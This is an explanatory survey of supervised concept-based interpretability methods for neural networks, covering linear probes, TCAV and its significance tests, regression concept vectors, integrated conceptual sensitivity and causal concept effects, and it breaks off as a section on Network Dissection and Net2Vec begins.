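# Supervised concept-based explanation of neural networks and what it assumes about how concepts are represented

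## Explaining a network through concepts chosen by people

Supervised concept-based explanation methods describe the inner workings of a trained neural network in words that people already use. A person picks a concept, such as "striped" or "bus", and gathers some inputs that show it and some that don't. They then fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the network's internal values, and treat the classifier's weights as the network's version of the concept. In most of these methods, the weights form a single vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in the space of internal values.

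The methods were first developed mainly for image classifiers. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty of them and names TCAV, which works on whole images, and Net2Vec, which works on regions of an image, as the cornerstones of the field. Schwalbe wrote the review at a car-parts company and focuses on safety, so that engineers can check a network against common knowledge, such as that eyes usually belong to something that can move. To do this, they first have to find out how the network represents "eye".

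### One image inside a classifier

ResNet-50 is an image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A picture of a zebra enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes these 150,528 numbers through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new block of numbers from the previous layer's block. A unit is the part of a layer that computes one number, called the unit's activation for that picture.

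Further along, the grid gets coarser and the list of numbers at each position gets longer. Near the end, the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7, with 2,048 numbers at each position (Alain and Bengio, 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*). The positions still line up roughly with places in the photograph. A channel consists of the numbers at the same place in all 49 lists, in effect the output of one pattern detector applied at every position. The network uses this block of numbers to compute a score for each category, and "zebra" should get the highest score.

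An input's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces at a chosen layer, and the layer's latent space is the space of all such lists. Researchers build this list in different ways. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, joins every activation in the layer into one vector, which here would have 100,352 entries. Alain and Bengio average each channel over the grid and keep 2,048 numbers, which saves a lot of memory but loses information about where things were in the picture. Net2Vec uses a separate vector for each grid position, called an activation-map pixel, which contains the 2,048 numbers at that position.

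None of these numbers comes with a label. A person can print out all 100,352 and be no wiser about whether the stripes mattered.

### What a heat map leaves out

The best-known way to explain an image classifier's decision is a heat map, also called a saliency map. It colours each pixel of the input according to how much a slight change in that pixel would change the score of the chosen category, so the viewer can see which parts of the picture influenced the decision.

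Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate a limitation of heat maps with a picture of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". The heat map highlights the car, but it doesn't show whether the tag depended on the pixels being red, belonging to a car, or belonging to a sporty one. Nor can anyone tell from it what the classifier would do with a red bus or a grey sports car. Kim and colleagues add the practical objections that a heat map concerns a single picture, so drawing a conclusion about zebras in general means inspecting many maps by eye, and that users cannot choose which property the method examines.

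They also tested heat maps on people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written across the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed approximately whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers then looked at heat maps from two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result is worse than the sports car example would suggest, because the caption and the cab are in different parts of the image. The workers only had to judge where the evidence was, which is what a heat map is meant to show. However, the study tested only two kinds of heat map, and others may work better.

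To explain the sports car example with concepts, one would collect pictures of red things, cars and sporty things, and measure separately how the tag depends on each property. The result for redness describes the property itself, regardless of which pixels are red, and can hold for a whole category of images at once.

### What counts as a concept

Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples. To define "curly", a user supplies pictures of curly hairstyles and curly textures as positive examples, and random pictures as negative ones. The concept does not have to be one of the network's output categories, and the pictures do not have to come from its training data. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. But the pictures are the concept's only definition, so if every photograph in the "striped" set happens to show an animal, the set defines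 "striped animal" just as well as "striped".

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more abstractly, as any function $c: \mathcal{X} \to [0,1]$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. A value of 1 means that the input shows the concept, 0 means that it does not, and values in between mean that it shows the concept to some degree.

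Defining a concept by examples is roughly like giving a short table of values for the function $c$. Each positive example fixes $c(x)=1$ for one input, each negative example fixes $c(x)=0$ for another, and the values for all other inputs remain open. Infinitely many functions agree with any given set of labeled pictures, so the fitted classifier may differ from the function the user has in mind.

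The function definition is also very broad, since it includes properties that nobody has a word for. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) reports that most work in the field uses "concept" to mean something that natural language can describe, such as an object, a part, a material, a colour or a kind of scene. It also quotes a stricter definition from the survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), which requires a concept to be important for the model's decisions. This requirement is awkward for supervised methods, because users often test a concept to learn whether the network ignores it, and an ignored property would not count as a concept under the stricter definition. For these methods, it makes more sense to define a concept as a property that people can name and that an input can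 show, and to use the test to find out whether it is important.

Kůr and colleagues use their definition to put very different methods into one notation. They split the network $f$ at the chosen layer into $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ turns an input into its activation vector and $g$ turns that vector into a prediction. A concept extractor $e = \sigma \circ \pi$ takes an activation vector and returns a number between 0 and 1. Here $\pi$ computes some representation of the concept, and $\sigma$ converts that into a degree of presence. Concept detection, in their terms, is the search for an extractor such that $e(h(x)) \approx c(x)$. TCAV's classifier is the case in which $\pi(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + \beta$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and $\sigma$ returns 1 if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The notation separates the concept $c$, which is defined on the inputs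 independently of the network, from the vector $w$, which is one way of trying to track $c$ in the latent space.

### Chosen or discovered, added afterwards or built in

In a supervised method, the user names the concept first, whereas an unsupervised method looks for recurring patterns in the activations that people then try to name. ACE, an unsupervised method for images that Schwalbe describes, cuts pictures into patches, groups patches with similar activations, and takes the centre of each group as a concept vector. One group may consist of wheels, while another may be impossible to describe. Users must also name the patterns found by sparse autoencoders, which *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining language models, describes as a common discovery tool.

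Unsupervised methods have an advantage in coverage, which the framework of Kůr and colleagues quantifies. Many of these methods include a decoder that reconstructs the activation vector from the discovered concepts. If the average reconstruction error is $r$, and the rest of the network magnifies any change in the activations by at most a factor of $L$, then the concepts suffice to recover the network's output with an error of at most $L \cdot r$. On ResNet-50, the bound held in every configuration but was loose. Actual errors were about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier.

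A supervised method has no decoder, so it has no such guarantee. Someone who tests "striped" and "hoofed" on a zebra classifier may get two clear positive results and still miss the property that mattered most. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) points out this limitation for TCAV. However, a supervised method does give users an answer about the concept they cared about.

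Concept-based methods also differ in when the concepts enter. Post-hoc methods such as TCAV analyse a trained network without changing it. Other methods build the network around concepts from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each named concept, and the prediction depends only on those units. A vehicle classifier might first estimate "has wheels" and "has wings", then use those estimates to choose between car and aeroplane. Kim and colleagues made TCAV post-hoc because many users already have a network that works well and don't want to replace it. Both approaches can work with or without labelled concepts. For example, ACE is a post-hoc method that doesn't use them, while the standard bottleneck model does.

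### The common recipe

Post-hoc supervised methods differ in many details but share four steps.

1. Collect labelled examples: inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not.
2. Run them through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation vector of each one at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation vector.
4. Read the classifier's weights as the concept vector.

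For a linear classifier, the third step means choosing a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\bigl(y_j,\; w \cdot a_j + b\bigr),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation vector of example $j$, $y_j$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and $L$ is a penalty for wrong predictions. The points at which $w \cdot a + b = 0$ form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a flat sheet, with the predicted positives on one side and the predicted negatives on the other. The vector $w$ stands at right angles to the sheet and points to the positive side.

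Language researchers use nearly the same procedure and call it probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Most probing work stops after the third step and reports how accurate the classifier, or probe, is. Alain and Bengio, who brought probes to image networks, compare them to thermometers that one can insert at many places in a network without disturbing it. The further step of reading a probe's weights as a concept requires assumptions that measuring its accuracy does not.

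### Why the classifier is linear

Linear classifiers are used partly because they are convenient. A linear classifier reduces to one vector, with one weight per activation. One can measure the angle between the vectors for "striped" and "dotted", or move an activation vector in the "striped" direction and measure the change in the zebra score. A classifier with hidden layers doesn't reduce to a single vector, and is itself a smaller network that needs explaining. Schwalbe includes simplicity in the definition of the field for this reason, and Lee and colleagues find that essentially all post-hoc supervised methods are based on linear models.

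The other reason for using a weak classifier is that a powerful one might learn the concept itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that as long as the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A large probe could therefore learn for itself what stripes look like, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network. Alain and Bengio make the same point using information theory. Layers never add information about the input, so the raw pixels already contain whatever information a later layer does. Their example is a photograph of a lion printed as a page of computer code, which contains the whole image but wouldn't help someone notice a lion nearby. A network's layers change how easy the information is to extract, which a weak classifier can measure.

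Hewitt and Liang measured the difference on ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the same 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammatical information in the vectors cannot help with the control task, so a probe can only memorise which tag goes with each word.

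| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and over twenty points higher on the control task, where the tags were random. This is good evidence for preferring linear probes, though, as Hewitt and Liang acknowledge, the linear probe's 71% on random tags is a lot of memorising for a probe that is supposed to be weak. Limiting the larger probe to ten hidden units reduced its accuracy on the control task to 80.6%, while it kept 97.2% on the real task. Belinkov notes that the test suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences. Whole images raise the same difficulty, since they have no obvious counterpart to a recurring word.

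On ResNet-50, a linear probe trained to name an image's category was wrong 99% of the time at the input and 31% of the time near the end of the network. Alain and Bengio had averaged each channel first, which would leave the probe at the input with little more than the picture's mean colours, so the drop does not prove that the network made the categories easier for a linear probe to identify. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, their linear probes on an untrained network were wrong only 8% of the time at the start and 2% after some layers of random weights. Whether a linear probe can learn a concept alone therefore depends on the concept, and an untrained copy of the network is a useful comparison.

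Some researchers reject the preference for simple probes. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that anyone who wants to know how much information the activations carry should use the most powerful probe available, since a weak one will miss whatever the network stores in a more complicated form. This is right about total information, but people who explain networks through concepts mostly want to find a concept in a form that the next layer could extract with a weighted sum and that a person can treat as one object.

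### Whether the network holds the concept, and how

Researchers use this method to find out whether a layer holds information about a concept, and in what form. For example, if the classifier separates new striped pictures from new plain ones well, and does much better than a classifier fitted to an untrained network's activations, the layer holds some information about stripes. Failure is harder to interpret, because the layer may lack the information or may hold it in a form that a flat boundary can't separate.

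The concept vector is supposed to show how the network represents a concept. For "striped", it gives a particular direction, to which some channels contribute a lot and others hardly at all. High accuracy does not establish that this is the direction the network uses, since several quite different vectors can sort the same examples equally well.

Neither result shows that the network *uses* the concept in its predictions. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained language models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. To test whether the network uses a concept, TCAV also measures how the prediction changes when the activations move along the concept vector.

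## Concept vectors for whole images: the TCAV method

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) gives a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, output category and network layer. For "striped" and "zebra", the number is the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would go up if their activations at that layer moved slightly in the "striped" direction.

### From example pictures to a score

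TCAV begins with the common recipe, usually with random pictures as the negative examples. Each picture $x$ has an activation vector $h(x)$ at the chosen layer, and a linear classifier fitted to these vectors has a weight vector $w$ for the concept $C$. Dividing $w$ by its own length gives the concept activation vector, or CAV:

$$v_C = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said et al., 2026) lists several later ways to compute the vector and a method that replaces it with a region.

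The rest of the network, $g_k$, turns an activation vector into a raw score for category $k$. (Networks convert these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities at the very end.) The gradient $\nabla g_k(h(x))$ lists, for each activation, how fast the score rises as that activation increases. The sensitivity of picture $x$ to the concept is the directional derivative of the score along the CAV:

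$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \varepsilon v_C) - g_k(h(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C$$

If this derivative is positive, a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score of this picture. Many heat maps use the same kind of derivative, but with respect to individual pixels.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures in category $k$ with a positive sensitivity. With $X_k$ as the set of those pictures,

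$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\lvert \{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\} \rvert}{\lvert X_k \rvert}$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every picture towards the category, and a score near 0 means it pushes almost every picture away. An unimportant concept should score near 0.5, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes as no consistent effect.

### Five zebras in two dimensions

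Suppose the layer has only two units and the CAV for "striped" is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has length 1. Five zebra pictures have these gradients:

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.6 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| 5 | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | no |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

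The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If picture 5 had the gradient $(-10, 0)$, its sensitivity would be −8 and the average over the five pictures would drop from 0.28 to −1.16, but the score would stay at 0.6. A much smaller change can affect the score if it moves a sensitivity across zero. Changing the gradient of picture 3 to $(-1, 1.4)$ raises its sensitivity from −0.2 to 0.04 and the score from 0.6 to 0.8.

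Kim and colleagues count signs because the result is easy to interpret for a whole category, but they note that a measure could also take size into account. Schnoor and colleagues propose such a measure, replacing each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S_{C,k}(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity of exactly zero then counts as half a vote. With $\alpha = 1$, the five zebras score 0.60, and changing picture 3 as above moves this only to 0.62. Their main argument is that counting signs is unreliable for concepts with no real influence. More examples make the CAV itself more stable, but if the true sensitivity is zero, the estimated sign remains equally likely to be positive or negative however many examples the user adds. The smooth version still caps each picture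 at one vote, so a sensitivity of −8 barely differs from one of −3.

TCAV also has a problem close to the network's output. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so every picture has the same sensitivity and the score can only be 0 or 1. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, make this argument about a variant of TCAV, whose scores became steadily more extreme towards the output. Kim and colleagues read scores in late layers as showing a more direct influence on the prediction, but some of that apparent influence comes from how the score is calculated.

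### Is the score better than chance?

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to compare the mean $\bar{T}$ of the $n$ resulting TCAV scores with 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. They keep a concept only if the difference from 0.5 is significant after a correction for multiple tests. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), who consulted the method's developers, report in *Best of both worlds* that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs, which are fitted only to random pictures. This comparison makes more sense in late layers, where a single random direction can easily score 0 or 1.

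A concept can pass the significance test even if it has almost no consistent effect. With 500 runs, a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, $t$ is about 3.4, which is easily significant. The runs also share the same positive examples. If all the "striped" photographs show animals, all 500 vectors will lean towards "animal", and their agreement will look like evidence for stripes.

Pfau and colleagues found that the t-test lets too much through. They tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Kim and colleagues had also used, on pairs that looked unrelated: colours for the category "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV found a significant effect in every case. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept examples, fits a vector to each shuffled set, and counts how often a shuffled vector scores at least as far from 0.5 as the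 real one:

$$p = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\bigl(\lvert T_m - 0.5 \rvert \ge \lvert T - 0.5 \rvert\bigr)$$

$T$ is the real score and $T_1, \dots, T_M$ are the scores from $M$ shuffles. For textures and sharks, the permutation test reduced the share of significant results from 100% to 60%. With the paper's own sensitivity measure, the share was 93% under the t-test and 13% under the permutation test, so most of the improvement came from the test. However, nobody knows whether GoogLeNet ignores colour when it identifies aprons, so some of these "false positives" may be true positives.

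### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and to Inception V3, a later network of the same family. Many of their experiments used relative CAVs, which use related concepts as the negatives. For example, the negatives for "striped" could be dotted and meshed textures, so the vector captures what sets stripes apart from other patterns.

Some results matched common sense. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras, and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other results pointed to biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and the category "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race. For "dumbbell", arms mattered more than the other concepts tested, which fitted an earlier observation that images generated to activate a network's dumbbell unit showed an arm holding the weight. The t-test also removed a misleading result in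 one GoogLeNet layer, where "dotted" had scored high for zebras.

They also checked whether the vectors corresponded to the intended concepts by sorting new pictures by the angle between their activations and a CAV. Sorting pictures of stripes with a "CEO" vector put pinstripes first, and sorting pictures of neckties with a "model women" vector put women wearing neckties first. These results are reassuring, but they also show that a vector can capture other features of the example pictures, such as the clothes CEOs wear in photographs.

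The strongest evidence came from the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that Kim and colleagues also used to test heat maps. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and compared each network's TCAV scores with its accuracy on pictures without captions. One set of CAVs represented the image, and another, learned from pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled, represented the caption.

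For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high in all four networks, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high too. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became noisier. TCAV therefore tracked what the networks relied on, in a setting where people reading heat maps did no better than guessing. But the pixels in the caption examples had been shuffled to remove the link between each caption and its picture. Users who collect examples of a natural concept can rarely remove such links.

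One test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 based on photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant sign. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The accuracy figures had already shown that the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and this score suggested a reason. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

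### Concepts that come in degrees

Many medical concepts are awkward to express as present or absent. Every cell nucleus has an area, and pathologists give a tumour a higher grade when its nuclei are larger. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replace the classifier with a linear regression. Each example $x_j$ comes with a measurement $c_j$, such as average nucleus area, and the regression concept vector minimises

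$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bigl(c_j - v \cdot h(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of examples. The vector points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. The sensitivity is again the directional derivative, now of the predicted probability of a tumour.

To summarise the sensitivities, Graziani and colleagues use a score that takes their size into account:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

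$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. Dividing by the largest absolute value among the tested concepts puts the scores between −1 and 1. A poorly fitted concept gets a score near zero because its $R^2$ is small. The score doesn't measure the strength of an effect, because multiplying all the sensitivities by ten also multiplies $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ by ten and leaves $Br$ unchanged.

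They trained a network on more than 40,000 image patches of lymph node tissue to detect breast cancer, and it reached 92.4% accuracy. Their concepts were six measurements of the nuclei, taken from 300 patches in another dataset. The table gives the scores of the two most informative texture measurements.

| Texture measurement | TCAV score | $Br$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correlation (how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other) | 0.1 | −1 |

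Higher contrast pushed the prediction towards "tumour", and higher correlation pushed it away. This agrees with the grading system that pathologists use, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign. The Euler coefficient, which describes the holes in a shape, had an unstable fit and an average $R^2$ near zero, so its vector was probably a random direction. Its TCAV score still had a p-value of 0.01, at the threshold for significance, while its $Br$ score had a p-value of 1.0.

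### Concepts that a network encodes but doesn't use

A probe can find a concept that the network encodes but never uses. TCAV's sensitivities are meant to distinguish such concepts from those the network uses, which works only if the derivative is zero for an unused concept.

A two-unit layer shows why this often fails. Suppose pictures show a single bar, unit 1 encodes whether it is vertical, and unit 2 encodes whether it is green. The score for "vertical" depends only on unit 1, with gradient $(1, 0)$ for every picture, so the sensitivity to a perfect colour vector $(0, 1)$ is zero. But a classifier fitted to a finite set of examples will hardly ever find the perfect vector, and because TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, a small tilt in either direction produces an extreme score. If the classifier finds $(0.28, 0.96)$, every picture has a sensitivity of 0.28 and the TCAV score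 for "green" is 1. If it finds $(-0.28, 0.96)$, the score is 0.

Schrouff and colleagues, including Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with red and green equally common in both groups. Orientation alone determined the right answer, and the network made no mistakes on the test pictures. Linear classifiers could still detect colour from its activations. The network was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers, with a positive influence in some layers and a negative one in another. In larger networks that recognised either objects or the scenes behind them, TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts flipped between 0 and 1 when the researchers refitted the concept vectors on resampled examples.

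Their remedy is integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which averages the derivative over a path instead of measuring it at one point. It needs a baseline $a'$, an activation vector that stands for the absence of information. With $a = h(x)$,

$$ICS_{C,k} = \bigl((a - a') \cdot v_C\bigr) \int_0^1 \nabla g_k\bigl(a' + t(a - a')\bigr) \cdot v_C \; dt$$

where $g_k$ now gives the probability of category $k$. If the baseline is the same activation vector with some of the concept removed, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$, this simplifies to $g_k(a) - g_k(a')$, the amount of probability that the picture loses along with the concept. On the bars, colour scored close to zero and orientation about 50% in either direction.

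The two scores can lead to very different conclusions about bias. For the category "basketball", the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jerseys all had TCAV scores of 1, while perceived gender scored 0.85 and perceived race 0.91. ICS ranked the ball first, and its values for gender and race were no different from those of vectors fitted to shuffled labels. The high TCAV scores are therefore weak evidence of bias, though Schrouff and colleagues warn that the ICS result doesn't prove the network unbiased. ICS also depends on the baseline, and its ability to tell used concepts from unused ones fell to a third on the bars when there were few examples for the size of the layer.

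They also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People who saw no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those who saw concept scores for the whole category were right 65% of the time. Adding ICS scores for each picture raised this to 82%. The category-wide scores didn't improve people's predictions, but this was a hard test for such scores because the task was about single pictures, many of them deliberately difficult.

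### Steps longer than a derivative

A derivative describes what happens at a point. The same derivative, as Schrouff and colleagues note, can belong to a picture whose probability would rise from 0.9 to 0.92 and to one whose probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Pfau and colleagues therefore take a step of fixed length $\eta$ along the CAV and measure the change in the predicted probability:

$$s_{C,k}(x) = g_k(h(x) + \eta v_C) - g_k(h(x))$$

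To test which measure is more accurate, they needed images in which they could change a concept and nothing else. They took images of lymph node tissue and raised the contrast of the cancerous ones, so that a network trained on them would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is almost invisible, and recorded how much the prediction changed. A good measure should rank the images in the same order as the size of these changes in prediction.

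The finite step put 92% of pairs of images in the right order and TCAV's derivative only 45%, when guessing would give 50%. These figures come from the layer where the derivative did worst. In the three other layers reported, the derivative got 68% to 70% of pairs right and the finite step 83% to 91%, so the finite step was consistently better, but the derivative usually contained some information. On pictures of clothing with altered textures, the finite step got 64% right and the derivative 53%. In that test, the activations changed in different directions for different pictures, which no method based on a single vector can capture.

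A longer step can lead to an activation vector that no real picture would produce, and the network's response to that vector may have little to do with stripes or contrast.

### Correlated concepts and causal effects

The directional derivative is a causal measurement in a sense, since it describes how the output changes if someone changes the activations. But changing the activations along $v_C$ may not amount to changing the concept. In the example with two units, the colour vector was tilted towards "vertical". If the tilt is due to chance, it varies from run to run and a good significance test should detect it, but if most of the green examples also happen to be vertical, every run will tilt the same way.

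Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of a dataset in which bicycles and cars often appear together. Editing the cars out of the pictures might leave a classifier's "bicycle" output unchanged, yet an explanation method could still report that cars matter. They define the causal effect of a concept on a classifier $f$ as

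$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

where $I$ is an image and $do(C = 1)$ means that someone adds the concept to the image while keeping everything else the same. Without the $do$, the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain cars with pictures that don't, and these differ in many other ways.

Goyal and colleagues also used images of red and green bars, in which they could recolour a bar without changing the rest of the image. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars but only 10% of the vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change its prediction, so the causal effect was zero, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. When colour was balanced between the orientations, they reported that TCAV correctly found no effect, a better result than Schrouff and colleagues later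 got from balanced bars.

Changing a concept in an ordinary photograph is harder than recolouring a bar, so a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, was trained to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. The table compares the estimates from these pairs and the TCAV scores with the effect of changing the concept directly. For blonde hair, the direct effect is also an estimate, made with another image generator that can change hair colour.

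| Concept | Categories | Share with the concept | Direct effect | Generator's estimate | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | horizontal / vertical bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Red | horizontal / vertical bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Red | horizontal / vertical bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | bathrooms / showers | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
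| Pasted object | bathrooms / showers | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | bathrooms / showers | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | women / men | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | women / men | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Blonde hair | women / men | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two measures use different scales. The causal effect measures a change in probability, and zero means no influence. TCAV counts pictures, and its neutral value is 0.5. A TCAV score of 1.00 for a causal effect of 0.58 is therefore not an error in itself, and within each dataset the TCAV scores rise with the effect. But a score of 0.76 for a network that ignores colour is clearly wrong, and scores of 0.94 to 1.00 correspond to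 effects from 0.18 to 0.69.

Kim also co-authored this paper, and replies to it have mostly accepted the criticism. Schrouff and colleagues state that their integrated score has the same problem because it uses the same vectors, and they recommend inspecting the examples carefully or using causal methods. Some applied work now uses more cautious wording. *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* reports that TCAV linked visible bone or tendon to predictions of severe infection, and calls this an association, "not causal proof".

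The causal definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which Goyal and colleagues admit may fail when concepts exclude each other. It can also give a misleading answer when one concept causes another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) studies a classifier that rates faces as attractive or not. Makeup can make eyebrows look more arched and noses more pointed, and the measured effect of makeup was larger when the calculation included these changes than when only the makeup changed. Which number is right depends on what the user wants to know. With text, people can make the changes themselves. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for explanation methods that pairs restaurant reviews with versions that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the noise.

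### Testing TCAV on skin cancer classifiers

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, compared TCAV with interventions on concepts that dermatologists use. They trained a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, to generate pictures of skin lesions. The model had a separate control for each of seven concepts from a diagnostic checklist. They estimated a concept's effect by turning up its control and recording a classifier's response.

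To check the method, they trained classifiers to detect a single concept, so that the right answer was known. Their first attempt failed by a rule they had fixed in advance. The classifier for "blue-whitish veil" had been trained on two groups of images that differed far more in blood vessels and pigment network than in veil, and the generator's results reflected those differences. TCAV passed the same test, ranking veil as the most important concept. As Rahman and colleagues point out, this success was circular, because TCAV's examples of veil came from the same labels and had the same flaw.

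They then built 16 new classifiers from pairs of images that differed in one of four concepts and matched closely on the other six. The interventions identified the right concept for all 16, as did a plain regression of each classifier's output on measured concepts. TCAV identified it for 11. It failed on all four classifiers that used a vision transformer, an architecture that treats an image as a sequence of patches, but on only one of the twelve that used ResNet-50, the kind of network for which Kim and colleagues designed it. However, matching removes most of the correlation between concepts, so these results cannot show how well TCAV or the regression would perform on the correlated concepts in ordinary medical data.

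TCAV ranked concepts less consistently than the interventions did. Between pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.32 for TCAV and 0.88 for the interventions. On a classifier trained with randomly shuffled diagnoses, TCAV's largest effect was 83% as large as the typical figure for real melanoma classifiers. For the interventions, the figure was 2%, or 47% after adjusting for how little that classifier's output varied.

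The generator also did not isolate the concepts well. According to a separate network that measured the concepts, turning up the pigmentation control increased the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2. For three of the seven concepts, the control did not reliably raise its own concept more than the other controls did. An intervention with such a generator can confuse correlated concepts much as a CAV can, so Rahman and colleagues describe each result as the response to a control, which may change several concepts at once.

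## Concept vectors for image regions: Network Dissection and Net2Vec

Because TCAV works on whole images, it can't show whether a zebra classifier detects stripes on the animal or on the fence behind it. Network Dissection and Net2Vec instead use the activations at each position in an image to predict whether that position shows the concept, a task called concept segmentation.

### Every position becomes an example

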